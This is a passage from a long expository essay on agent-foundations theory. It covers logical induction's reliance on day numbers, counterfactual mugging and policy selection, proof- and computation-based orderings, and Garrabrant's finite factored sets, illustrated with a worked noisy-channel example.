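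Demski sees merging different kinds of order as an advantage. *Logical Time* describes a toy model in which a fact's logical time is the time at which a theorem prover reaches it. One agent can then be "later" than another by having access to longer proofs or by using stronger axioms, which creates puzzles about which of two agents can predict the other. Logical inductors eventually learn to predict what stronger theories would predict, so Demski considers computation time and logical strength "more or less the same" for them. This defence is limited because no theorem establishes how much of this they have learned by any particular day.

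The objection makes most sense as a complaint about agency. Garrabrant told Filan that he had been trying to understand time, decisions and agents that model themselves and each other. His short definition of agency is time travel, because an agent's model of the future affects what it does now. For example, someone drives to a shop because they are going to eat later. In their plan, the meal causes the drive, but physically the drive comes first. Garrabrant suggested that an agent might be something whose different notions of time disagree, and called this "a vague hope". The only order built into logical induction is the order of the days. Its sentences can describe clocks, shops and meals, but a logical inductor does not act, and the theory does not describe the effects of choices.

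There is some evidence that this causes difficulties when choices are added to the theory. *Logical Time* reports that agents which use logical inductors to make decisions "more or less" come to play correlated equilibria with one another. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal tells each player what to do, and no player gains by disobeying it. The only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, because defecting always gives a higher payoff, so these agents would defect where two FairBots cooperate. Demski attributes this to the agents learning from many similar situations but considering only the payoff of the one decision in front of them. The fault may therefore lie in the decision rule rather than in the days. The theorems about logical inductors are unaffected either way, because none of them covers decisions.

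Garrabrant's attempt to show a practical need for a better notion of time was not very convincing. His example was "myopia", building an AI system that does not look far ahead. Filan pointed out that physical time seems good enough for this, since one could ask for a system that cares only about the next 10 seconds. Garrabrant answered that the hard part is telling what a system is trying to do, and conceded that his example had more to do with counterfactuals and the boundary between an agent and its surroundings than with time.

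### Why a limited reasoner needs steps

The simplest defence of logical induction's use of days is that thinking takes steps. A person or computer partway through a calculation has beliefs that will change when the calculation ends. A theory that described only the final beliefs would again assume logical omniscience. The order of the steps is also easy to explain, since each step of a program starts from the previous one's result. If time is causality, as Garrabrant holds, this dependence is an example of time.

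Counting steps even helps with Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega runs an exact copy of the person's reasoning on Monday, and the person goes through the same reasoning on Tuesday. The thousandth step happens on both days but has only one position in the count, so the choice has one position too, as Garrabrant wanted. But the count orders the steps of only one computation at a time, so it doesn't determine whether one FairBot's cooperation comes before the other's.

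This defence also depends on the order of the days being the order in which the reasoning happens, which the criterion does not require. Any computable sequence of price lists counts as a market, so a program could in principle calculate the prices for day 100 without ever calculating those for day 99. The standard algorithm does work through the days in order, but other algorithms that satisfy the criterion need not.

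Demski has a more ambitious defence, based on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, which allows almost any single change of mind. Jeffrey rejects the usual rule that people should change their beliefs only by learning something for certain and applying Bayes' theorem, because the betting argument for that rule assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how a person will revise their beliefs. Someone in the middle of a long calculation doesn't know this about themselves. Demski argues that the important standards apply to how beliefs develop over many changes.

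In one of Demski's examples, a Bayesian watches a fair coin being tossed but considers only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3, and starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. The number of heads and the number of tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, the two possibilities return to 1/2, and the next toss moves one to 2/3 and the other to 1/3, so the probabilities never settle. Every revision follows Bayes' theorem, but somebody could profit forever by buying at 1/3 and selling at 2/3. Each day's probabilities are consistent, so no rule about a single day's beliefs would exclude this mistake.

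The Bayesian could answer that a fair coin should have been on the list of possibilities from the start. Demski replies that no reasoner can list every possibility for a world that contains the reasoner, so good reasoning has to work when the truth is missing from the list. This is a strong argument for standards that apply across time, such as the logical induction criterion.

Demski also thinks a reasoner should trust the beliefs it would reach by continuing to think, but not necessarily those it might acquire in other ways, such as by taking a drug. The criterion does not draw this distinction. Suppose a reasoner follows one logical inductor for three days and then switches permanently to another over the same deductive process. Its beliefs differ from the second inductor's only on those three days, so it still satisfies the criterion.

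For the same reason, someone could post the first hundred price lists of a logical inductor, or any other finite number of them, in reverse order without violating the criterion. Demski's argument gives good reasons to judge a reasoner by how its beliefs develop, but it presupposes that those beliefs come in an order. The criterion provides no basis beyond the numbering for calling day 5 later than day 4.

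## Ordering logical facts by proof or by computation

Reversing the order of a logical inductor's first hundred price lists does not violate the logical induction criterion, but it can change the advice an agent gets from them. Suppose Omega, the predictor from Newcomb's problem, tells someone that a distant digit of pi is even and asks for $100. Omega says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given them $10,000, provided they are the kind of person who pays the $100 when the digit is even. Omega predicts people well and is honest, so the digit is even and paying brings nothing in return.

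Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, set out this bargain with a coin toss in place of the digit. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. For the digit, let p be the price in dollars of "the digit is even". A policy of paying is then worth

$$10{,}000\,(1-p) - 100\,p \;=\; 10{,}000 - 10{,}100\,p$$

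dollars. At p = 0.5 this is again $4,950, but at p = 0.999 it is a loss of about $90. The answer changes at about p = 0.990.

A logical inductor's price for this sentence may stay near 50 cents for a long time, but it must eventually approach $1, so on some day the advice changes from paying to refusing. The criterion doesn't specify which day's prices an agent should use. Using the earliest prices doesn't solve this, because early prices can be anything. A market could price the sentence at 99.9 cents on day 5, 50 cents on day 500 and 99.9 cents again from day 50,000 onward.

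### The case against using the latest prices

Nesov points out that someone who knew about the deal before the coin toss would want to bind themselves to pay, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refuse. In the same way, an agent on day 500 has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will still pay on day 50,000, even though later prices are generally better informed, which seems a good reason to use them and refuse.

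Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes this conflict between earlier and later selves. An agent uses its starting probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation, and then follows the policy whatever it observes. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time and sketch results for several versions of this theory.

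*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) argues that when the theory is applied to logical facts, an agent that bets on digits of pi seems forced to keep paying Omega forever, even once the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) says that a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit, should agree to pay, unlike a "smart" one. This is sensible, but the same agent can be stupid on day 500 and smart on day 50,000, so the rule still has to specify the day on which the agent's ability is judged.

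One can restate the bargain without impossible worlds, which avoids a commenter's objection to the 2012 essay that if the digit is odd, there is no fact about what a person would do after checking that it is even. At an early stage, when nobody can yet compute the digit, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everybody can compute it. If it is even, Omega pays $10 with the probability it estimated earlier. If it is odd, the agent decides whether to pay the $1. Judged from the early stage, an agent that reliably pays expects $4.50, and one that reliably refuses expects nothing. Every event in this version can happen, and it still matters which stage the agent chooses from.

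### An agent built on universal inductors

The updateless agent can use its probabilities from before the toss for a coin, but for a digit of pi it needs starting probabilities under which the digit is uncertain. The ordinary laws of probability rule these out, because anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. Garrabrant hoped to get such probabilities from universal inductors, the variant that receives no theorems. Their prices on each day form a complete probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. *universal inductors* describes how to match positions in the string to sentences of a theory and then condition on the theorems. An agent could seemingly choose its policy from the unconditioned distribution, as though it had not yet seen any theorems.

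Garrabrant tried this and found that it fails. To see why, let the string contain a 0 for each even digit of pi and a 1 for each odd one. A short program generates this string, so the limiting distribution gives its first n entries a probability a<sub>n</sub> that never falls below some fixed positive number. Since a<sub>n</sub> can only decrease as n grows, it approaches a positive limit L. For someone who has seen the first n entries, the probability that all the later ones also match pi is

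$$\frac{L}{a_n},$$

which approaches 1. If a<sub>n</sub> were 2% and L were 1.99%, for example, it would be 99.5%, already high enough for the agent to refuse. For any particular digit, the prices on late enough days come as close to these limiting values as one likes.

The unconditioned distribution is uncertain about which theory is right, but on late days it is nearly certain about what a calculation will yield. The day number still limits how much the traders compute, and traders who compute enough can predict the digit without any axioms. An early day's distribution could be uncertain about the digit, but then somebody would have to choose the day.

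Garrabrant also described what an agent can lose by consulting only its present prices. Suppose the agent knows a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not know. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also receives up to $100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. When the agent sees a 0, the extra payment is out of reach, so it takes the $10. When it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0, so it takes the $10 again. It averages $10. A policy of taking $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1 averages

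$$\tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac12 \times (10 + 100) = 57.5$$

dollars, once the predictor has learned to expect it. Poker players know this problem well, since someone who bets big only with good cards soon finds that nobody calls. A Bayesian agent could return to the probabilities it had before it saw the bit. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point for computations, only the price lists of earlier days.

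### Choosing a policy on an earlier day

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using one of those earlier price lists. An agent that has to act on day n goes back to a much earlier day f(n), such as the logarithm of n. With logarithms to base 2, day 20 chooses for day 1,048,576. It chooses among policies, each of which is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action:

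$$\text{best policy} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; E_{f(n)}\bigl(\text{payoff} \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi\bigr).$$

The agent then runs the winning program on the latest prices, so it still uses what it has learned since day 20, but the day-20 prices determine how. Demski's exact formula is slightly more complicated because sentences that mention n may be too long for anyone to trade on day f(n). The early market instead estimates the payoff for an unspecified day x with f(x) = f(n).

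In the digit bargain, the agent learns to pay whenever the digit is too hard for the market on day f(n) to compute. If f grows more slowly, the agent also learns to pay when the digit is easier, but it relies on cruder prices and takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off. He also calls the method "a dirty trick" and admits that it gives no guidance on how to choose f.

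The right choice of f depends partly on the predictor. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem can run the market only up to day g(n), the method works well when f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), because the predictor can then work out which policy the agent will select and respond to it. A weaker predictor might require a different f.

Going back too far can also cost money. Suppose Omega will pay $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if it is 0. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. An agent that looks first can agree to the deal only when the second bit is 1. The deal is then worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, and since this happens half the time, the average is 62.5 cents. But this holds only if Omega keeps the second bit fixed when it works out what the agent would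 have done. If Omega changes that bit too, the agent may do better by choosing before it looks. Neither the axioms nor the market's prices determine which facts Omega will keep fixed.

In the comments, Richard Ngo asked Demski why the market on an even earlier day, f(f(n)), couldn't be used to decide how to use the prices of day f(n) (in the example, roughly day 4 for day 20). Martín Soto answered that extra levels protect more against learning too much, but also give more influence to a poorly informed market. He considers the general problem unsolvable, because knowing which information to ignore requires either having already thought about it or having started with lucky beliefs. This seems right if the method has to work for every predictor, but a good choice of day may still exist for a narrower class of problems.

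Moving the day does not help with every problem, either. Demski's agents occasionally act at random, since they might otherwise never learn what an untried action does. In a problem called Troll Bridge, staying put is worth 5 and crossing the bridge is worth 10, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of these random experiments, leaving a payoff of 0. If the agent has a proof that crossing yields 0, it will cross only as an experiment, so the troll will blow up the bridge and crossing will yield 0. A proof that crossing yields 0 therefore implies that it does, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the market on day f(n) will eventually find it. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

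*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concludes that a decision looks different from each level of computing power and that none of these views is uniquely correct. Demski wrote the paper more than three years before Garrabrant's remark about time, so he was not answering that remark. But the paper is better evidence for the objection than anything in the interview, because it identifies a decision for which the theory needs an account of "earlier" and has only the day number.

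### Ordering facts by their proofs

Ordering the logical facts themselves might avoid the arbitrary day numbers. Demski's essay *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) starts from a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in their head, loses, and decides against the move. The imagined game exists within logic, and the real game depends on how the imagined one went, so it comes later in logical time.

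The title comes from applying this to games between agents. To predict how a game will go, an agent can study smaller versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Those versions come earlier in logical time, so in a sense the agent has a history with its opponent even if they meet only once. Demski suggests that two such agents could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma by playing tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's previous move.

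Demski says that logical time is an informal aid to intuition and that he doesn't want anyone to define it formally, except by working out which logical facts depend on which. In his toy model, a fact's time is when a theorem prover reaches it. Replying to a commenter who preferred the name "functional time", he wrote that logical truth is timeless, but that any logical system must have a proof ordering based on what follows from what.

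A proof orders its own lines, since modus ponens can't derive B until A and "if A then B" are available. But a theorem has many proofs, and a line that comes before B in one of them may be missing from another. Giving each theorem a single place in the order requires choosing a set of axioms and a way of searching for proofs. Adding a theorem to the axioms gives it a one-line proof, which can move it from late in the order to the beginning without changing what is true.

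One proposal for the digit bargain, in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, has Omega decide what the agent would have done by comparing the lengths of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega asks whether the agent would have paid if it had been even. Anything follows from a false assumption, so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both theorems. Under the proposal, Omega believes the one with the shorter proof.

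Suppose, with made-up lengths, that it takes 50 lines to prove from the agent's code that it pays when it sees an even digit, and 1,000 lines to prove that the digit is odd. The theorem that the agent pays if the digit is even then has a proof of about 50 lines. The theorem that it doesn't pay if the digit is even needs about 1,000, because the proof has to show that the digit is odd and the assumption therefore false. Omega correctly concludes that the agent would have paid. But if someone finds a 20-line proof that the digit is odd, both theorems have proofs of about 20 lines, and the comparison no longer reflects the agent's behaviour. Adding the digit to the axioms has the same effect.

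Another commenter asked why the agent should lose money because the digit has a short proof. One reply was that nobody would have agreed to the deal in advance either if the digit were easy. That may be reasonable, but how easy a digit is depends on the axioms used. Another participant expected agents who start from different theorems to have different ideas about which dependencies are natural. Proof order therefore replaces the choice of a day with the choice of a proof system. That may be an improvement where everyone uses the same axioms, but it doesn't explain why one fact comes before another.

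### Ordering the steps of computations

*UDT1.01* draws the line by how much effort a question takes to answer. A later self asks an earlier self the question, and the earlier self may think about it for a time proportional to the question's length. That allows about 12 units of time for the trillionth digit of pi and 15 for the quadrillionth, far too little to compute either, so the agent pays Omega. If Omega instead bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent knows the answer as soon as it has heard the question, so it refuses to pay.

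*UDT1.01* acknowledges that the line depends on notation. If Omega expresses "the billionth digit" as "the 1 + 1 + 1 + ... digit", the question takes months to state. By the time Omega finishes, the agent has computed the digit, so it keeps its money.

A more basic approach is to place each computing step after the steps whose results it needs. Working out (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) requires both sums before the product, but either sum can come first. Such an order is called partial because it can leave two items unordered. Leslie Lamport defined a partial order of this kind in 1978 for networks of computers that don't share a clock.

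In *Against Time in Agent Models* (2022), John Wentworth recommends using partial orders to describe agents. His example has two programs running side by side. The first changes a database entry from "foo" to "bar" and then writes "bar" to a second store, called a cache. The other reads the entry and then writes the value it read to the same cache. Each program performs its two steps in order, but the four steps can happen in six sequences. In one of them, the second program reads "foo" before the change and writes it to the cache last, leaving the cache out of date.

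Wentworth argues that no single timeline describes this system correctly. The first program's second step comes after its first, but a step of the other program may be neither before nor after either of them. On a timeline, that step would have to happen at the same moment as both of the first program's steps, so those two steps would also happen at the same moment as each other, even though one comes after the other.

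Unlike the day numbers, this order has a clear basis. But it depends on the program, and the digit bargain requires an order among the facts themselves. A program that computes pi from left to right finds the 999th digit before the 1,000th. In base 16, however, the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula gives a digit without computing the earlier ones. Correct programs share almost no order, because for any single digit there is a program that just prints it.

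*UDT1.01* also uses a partial order inside a modified logical inductor. In the standard algorithm, any price can depend on any other price from the same day. The modified version arranges sentences in an infinite hotel, with sentences of length k on floor k. A price on floor k on day m can depend only on prices from floors 1 to k and days 1 to m. For example, a price on floor 5 on day 3 depends on at most 15 combinations of floor and day. Each combination contains finitely many sentences, so a program can compute the prices one combination at a time. A price on floor 2 on day 6 and a price on floor 6 on day 2 can't depend on each other.

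This lets an early market answer questions about sentences it has never listed, which policy selection needs, but it weakens the market. Traders can't respond to an overpriced sentence by buying a shorter one, so some of the usual arguments against inconsistent prices no longer work. A trader that carries money to very distant floors may also wait so long to get it back that it trades only on extremely rare days. *UDT1.01* leaves several such problems unsolved. The construction also requires that no price depend on a later day's price, so it adds a second dimension to the day numbers without explaining them.

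### Observations that only grow

Arithmetic treats (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) and 45 as the same number, so computing the answer can only change what somebody has observed so far. The thesis *Events in Computation* models a computation as a set of events with relations among them. Its states, called configurations, contain the events that have happened so far. In the example, the events are the two sums and the product, and a configuration can't include the product without both sums. There are therefore five configurations: no events, each sum alone, both sums, and all three events. One configuration is later than another if it contains all of the other's events and at least one more.

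Domain theory, which Dana Scott introduced to give programs a mathematical meaning, generalizes this idea. *Partiality in Physics* describes a domain as a partially ordered set with built-in notions of completeness and approximation. One example is the collection of all sets of whole numbers, ordered by inclusion, in which a finite set is a partial object and the set of all whole numbers is a total one.

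In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Nesov suggested using such an order as logical time. The points are partial observations of a computation, and the propositions are certain sets of points, which mathematicians call open sets. Point y is at least as late as point x if every proposition true at x is also true at y:

$$x \le y \quad\text{means}\quad \text{every open set that contains } x \text{ also contains } y.$$

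Suppose a program prints digits one at a time. The observation "3" comes before "31", which comes before "314", but "314" and "315" are unordered because neither can develop into the other. "The second digit is 1" is an allowed proposition because once it is true, further printing can't make it false. "The program has printed fewer than three digits" is not allowed because it becomes false when the program prints a third digit. Nesov restricts propositions this way because an agent advances in logical time as it makes decisions, and if it reasons only with allowed propositions, everything it has learned stays valid.

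A deductive process fits this pattern because its sets of theorems only grow. A logical inductor's prices don't fit it, because a statement such as "This sentence costs more than 60 cents" can be true one day and false the next. "This sentence cost more than 60 cents on day 5" remains true, but it contains a day number. Domain theory could therefore describe how proofs accumulate, but it would need something more to describe the changing prices that make logical induction useful.

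The order also doesn't settle the digit bargain. Before the program prints the digit, the observation could continue with "even" or "odd", and neither is ordered before the other. An agent could choose its policy at that point, but the order gives no probabilities for the two continuations and no reason to choose then rather than earlier or later. The set of observations would also be different if the program printed the digit immediately instead of printing all the earlier digits first.

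Demski asked Nesov how the suggestion compared with Cartesian frames and factored sets, and said the important question was how well it would model the things they wanted to understand. Nesov replied that he had no such model, only a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study.

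## Deriving time from a factorization of possibilities

An order taken from proofs depends on the proof system, and one taken from computing steps depends on the program. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) instead derives an order from a set of possibilities described by independent questions. He calls one fact earlier than another if the questions it depends on are only some of those the other depends on. The proposal is part of the same project as his objection to logical induction, although he developed it for agents and causes in general.

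### Questions and factors

Suppose somebody sends one bit down a noisy line. Let X be the bit sent, which is 1 with probability 0.3. Let V be 1 if noise flips the bit, which happens with probability 0.1 whichever bit is sent. The bit received, Y, is 1 when X and V differ. The table labels each of the four possibilities by X followed by V. Its last column gives the probabilities if X and V were each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a case that will matter later.

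| Possibility | Y | Probability | Probability if both bits are fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 63% | 25% |
| 01 | 1 | 7% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 11 | 0 | 3% | 25% |

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty parts, with each element in exactly one part. One can read a partition as a question, with one part for each answer. "Which bit was sent?" divides the possibilities into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and "Which bit was received?" divides them into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. A set of four elements has 15 partitions.

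A factorization is a set of questions, each with at least two answers, such that every way of choosing one answer to each question leaves exactly one possibility. Garrabrant calls these questions factors. X and V form a factorization, as do X and Y, and V and Y. The fourth and last factorization is the single question "which possibility is it?". A set of six possibilities has 61 factorizations and a set of twelve has 13,638,241, but a set with a prime number of possibilities has only the single-question kind. A factored set is a set with one chosen factorization.

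The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. If the factors are X and V, the history of X is {X}, the history of V is {V}, and the history of Y, the received bit, is {X, V}, because determining Y requires both.

For any question, there is always a smallest set of factors that fixes the answer. Suppose the factors in a set C fix the answer, and so do the factors in another set D. Take two possibilities s and t that agree on every factor C and D share. The definition of a factorization guarantees that there is a third possibility that agrees with s on C and with t on all other factors. It gives the same answer as s because it agrees with s on C. It also agrees with t on all of D, since s and t agree on the shared factors, so it gives the same answer as t. Therefore s and t give the same answer, which means the shared factors are enough to fix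 it.

Writing h(X) for the history of X, Garrabrant defines two relations:

$$X \perp Y \ \text{ means } \ h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing, \qquad X \le Y \ \text{ means } \ h(X) \subseteq h(Y).$$

In the first case, X and Y are orthogonal, meaning they depend on no common factor. In the second, X is no later than Y, and strictly earlier if h(Y) contains a factor that h(X) lacks. So the sent bit and the noise are orthogonal, neither comes before the other, and both come strictly before the received bit.

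### Earlier as depending on less

Garrabrant also proves that X is no later than Y exactly when every question orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X. He considers this the more fundamental description of time, since it doesn't mention factors. If one thinks of orthogonal questions as ones that don't help answer each other, then a question that doesn't help answer a later question doesn't help answer an earlier one either.

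This order need not match clock time. Suppose Bob opens ten envelopes and afterwards tells Alice what was in three of them. Alice learns last, but her knowledge comes first in this order because it depends on only three envelopes, while Bob's depends on those three and seven more. Garrabrant accepts results like this, which is partly why he speaks of time and not of causality. They would be odd in a theory of physical events, but digits of pi have no dates, so an order based on dependence alone is closer to what one would want for them.

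The definition also gives Garrabrant much of what he wanted for loops. If one question is a rough version of another, the exact answer determines the rough one, so the rough question can never come later. Two copies of the same summary are the same partition, so they have the same history and there is no puzzle about which came first. He told Filan that his deepest difference from Pearl is that he thinks there is nothing real about a variable beyond the information it contains.

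But a rough description isn't always strictly earlier than the full one. The received bit is a rough version of the full record of X and V, since it leaves out which of them was 1, yet the bit and the record both have the history {X, V} and so belong to the same time. To break a loop, a predictor's rough model of an action has to depend on fewer factors than the action does, and leaving out detail doesn't ensure that.

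### Orthogonality and probability

The definitions so far involve no probabilities. To connect them to probability, Garrabrant considers distributions in which the factors are independent, so the probability of each possibility is the product of the probabilities of its answers. For example, the 3% for the possibility 11 in the table is 0.3 × 0.1.

He also needs to define orthogonality given a further fact. Let E be the event that the received bit is 0, which leaves the possibilities 00 and 11. The history of a question given E is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, the factors must determine the question's answer within E. Second, combining the answers to these factors from any member of E with the answers to the remaining factors from any other must give a member of E. For the question X, the set {X} meets the first condition but not the second, because combining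 X from 11 with V from 00 gives 10, which is not in E. The history of X given E is therefore {X, V}, and so is the history of V given E.

Two questions X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every answer to Z, their histories given that answer are disjoint. The sent bit and the noise are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given the received bit. Likewise, they are probabilistically independent, but not given the received bit. After a 0 is received, the probability that a 1 was sent is about 4.5%, and learning that the noise flipped the bit raises it to 100%.

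What Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem says that this agreement is general. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

$$P(x, z)\,P(y, z) = P(x, y, z)\,P(z)$$

for all answers x, y and z and every distribution in which the factors are independent. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, which says that once z is known, x provides no information about y.

If the histories are disjoint, the equation follows by multiplying out the probabilities. For the converse, Garrabrant treats both sides as polynomials in the probabilities of the factors' answers. If they are equal for all positive values, they must be the same polynomial, and he recovers the disjoint histories from the way polynomials factor. In the example, let a be the probability that X is 1 and b the probability that V is 1. Then

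$$P(X{=}1,\,Y{=}1) - P(X{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1) = a(1-a)(1-2b).$$

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 this is 0.168, so X and Y are dependent. It is zero for a few special values, such as b = 1/2, but the theorem requires it to be zero for all values of a and b. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves that two variables are orthogonal if they are independent throughout some open region of such distributions, however small. Variables that are not orthogonal can therefore be independent only for special distributions, such as those with b = 1/2 here.

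### Inferring the order from data

Someone who doesn't know the factors can sometimes work out the order from probabilities. Imagine an observer who has a long record of sent and received bits but has never heard of noise. The observer can ask how often the two bits differ, and so can define V. The record shows that V is independent of X. Reading this independence as orthogonality, the observer looks for every factored set that could lie behind the record, including sets with hidden detail that the record doesn't show. In all of them, X comes strictly before Y:

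1. Y and V together fix X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V are orthogonal, so X takes no factor from the history of V. The history of X therefore lies within that of Y.
3. The same argument with X and V exchanged puts the history of V within that of Y.
4. V is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in that of X, so X is strictly earlier.

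The same reasoning separates basic concepts from derived ones. In an example that Garrabrant gave Filan, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. The symbol is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. If the probabilities are suitably uneven, one can infer from them that colour comes before grueness.

### The difference from causal graphs

Pearl's causal graphs have one node for each variable. Given only the sent bit X and the received bit Y, his method finds that they are dependent but can't tell whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. Given V as a third variable, it would also conclude that X and V are causes of Y, because X and V are independent until one learns Y. Garrabrant's objection is therefore that Pearl's method takes the list of variables as given, when that list may be wrong, for instance because a doctor has misidentified a symptom.

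Giving Pearl's method every variable that one can define doesn't solve this problem, because many of those variables would be exact functions of others. Suppose Y is the average of several measurements and Z is that average plus some random error. The measurements provide no further information about Z once the average is known, and the average provides none once the measurements are known, since they determine it. If a causal graph implies both of these independences under d-separation, the rule for reading independence off the graph, it also implies that Z is independent of the measurements and the average together. That is false, so no causal graph represents exactly the independences that hold here. Orthogonality can represent them because it doesn't imply the third independence from the first two.

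In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant and colleagues show how to convert any causal graph into a factored set. If the graph has a single arrow from one binary variable, X, to another, Y, the set has three factors: the value of X, the value Y would take if X were 0, and the value Y would take if X were 1. The history of X contains only the first factor, and the history of Y contains all three. In general, one node comes strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The factored set also orders every question about the variables that has no node in the graph.

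Garrabrant's method has to deal with many more questions than Pearl's. Ten yes/no variables make ten nodes in Pearl's graph, but they allow 1,024 possibilities. Each way to partition those possibilities is a question, and the number of ways is enormous. Pearl's method can also infer some orders that Garrabrant's cannot, because it assumes more. Garrabrant admitted to Filan that he still pictured a causal graph when working through one of his own examples.

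### Agents and what they observe

A factored set with two factors, plus a rule that assigns an outcome to each possibility, contains almost the same information as one of Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. It leaves out only which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

Some of the earlier definitions carry over. For example, Garrabrant told Filan that one agent is part of another if the smaller agent's choices are orthogonal to the world given the larger agent's choices. The members of a team may argue among themselves, but if the team affects the world only through its official decisions, anyone who knows those decisions learns nothing more about the world from the arguments. Filan noticed that, strangely, the definition stays the same if the smaller agent and the world swap places, so it would make the world part of the team too.

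Garrabrant also defines what it means for an agent to observe an event. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the event happens and, if the event doesn't happen, to everything the agent cares about. An agent that has observed an event in this sense can safely decide as though the event were certain.

In the coin version of Nesov's bargain, the agent's choice doesn't affect the toss, so the first condition holds. The second fails because, when the coin lands the other way, Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done. The agent therefore sees the coin but doesn't observe it in Garrabrant's sense, which is a precise reason not to treat the toss as settled. Applying this to a digit of pi would require a set of possibilities in which the digit can be even or odd, and a way to decide which logical facts are the factors. Probabilities would be a natural basis for that decision,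 as they were for the noisy line.

### When both bits are fair

The inference breaks down if X and V are both fair. All four possibilities then have probability 25%, and Y is independent of X and of V. Treating every independence as orthogonality leads to a contradiction, because X would come strictly before Y since X and V are orthogonal, and by the same proof Y would come strictly before X since Y and V are orthogonal. Any two of the three questions form a factorization that fits the probabilities, and in that factorization the third question comes last.

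The problem arises even when only one bit is fair. If V is fair and X is still 1 with probability 0.3, then X is independent of both V and Y. Its independence from V puts V before Y, but its independence from Y puts Y before V. *Factored space models* illustrates such coincidences with a coin that lands one way 51% of the time, but it chooses the wrong coin. By the formula above, X stays independent of Y as long as V is fair, however biased X is.

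The axiom that fails is composition. If X is orthogonal to Y and to V, it is orthogonal to the two together:

$$X \perp Y \ \text{ and } \ X \perp V \ \text{ imply } \ X \perp (Y, V).$$

This has to hold in a factored set, because the history of the pair is the union of the two separate histories. Probabilistic independence can violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted by combining it with a string of random bits. Neither the random string nor the encrypted text alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal all of it. Similarly, with fair bits, Y and V are each independent of X but together determine it. If both were also orthogonal to X, composition would make X orthogonal to itself, which is possible only for a question whose answer never varies.

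Garrabrant uses a two-cell machine to illustrate the same point about time in the ordinary sense. At every step, the machine leaves the first cell alone and replaces the second with 1 if the cells differ and 0 if they match. If it starts with X and V, it contains X and Y after one step. The machine is reversible, so it never loses information. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the cells are independent at the start and dependent after one step, so an observer can tell which state came first. With fair bits, all four combinations of values are equally likely at both times, so the observer can't tell.

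For measurements of the physical world, it is reasonable to dismiss fair bits as a coincidence that almost never happens, but even there small biases are hard to use. If X and V are each 1 with probability 0.49, the correlation between X and Y is 0.02, and it takes about 10,000 observations to distinguish this from zero with any confidence.

Probabilities that express ignorance are different, because someone with no reason to prefer either answer will say exactly one half. Garrabrant told Filan that neither his framework nor Pearl's allows for fractions like 1/2 and 1/4 as something that just happens. Filan worried that this might exclude every probability a computer can output, since programs can produce only a negligible share of all real numbers. But the coincidences arise only where particular equations, such as 1 − 2b = 0, are satisfied, so the values 0.3 and 0.1 cause no difficulty.

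### Logical causality and the digits of pi

Soon after discovering logical induction, Garrabrant considered using its prices to infer logical causality, his term for which logical facts depend on which. He first thought of using Pearl's method, but later judged that it was bound to fail because so many sentences are exact functions of others. Factored sets remove that difficulty. He thought factored sets came much closer to the goal but were still "far from ready", and he named equal probabilities over four possibilities as a major obstacle.

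Let A be the sentence that one very distant digit of pi is odd, B the sentence that another is odd, and C the sentence that exactly one of the two is odd. One would expect A and B to come before C, since the obvious way to settle C is to calculate both digits and compare them. If no efficient method can predict the digits, a logical inductor will eventually assign such sentences a probability of about 1/2 each, and each of the four combinations of A and B about 1/4, the same probabilities as for the two fair bits.

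The prices would be the same if A and C were the basic facts and B recorded whether they differed. No method that uses only these prices can therefore put C last, with or without factored sets, so the obstacle is more than a defect in one axiom. Including more digits does not help. Three digits give eight patterns of odd and even, and there are 840 ways to factor eight possibilities into three yes/no questions. If all eight patterns have the same price, the prices fit all 840 factorizations.

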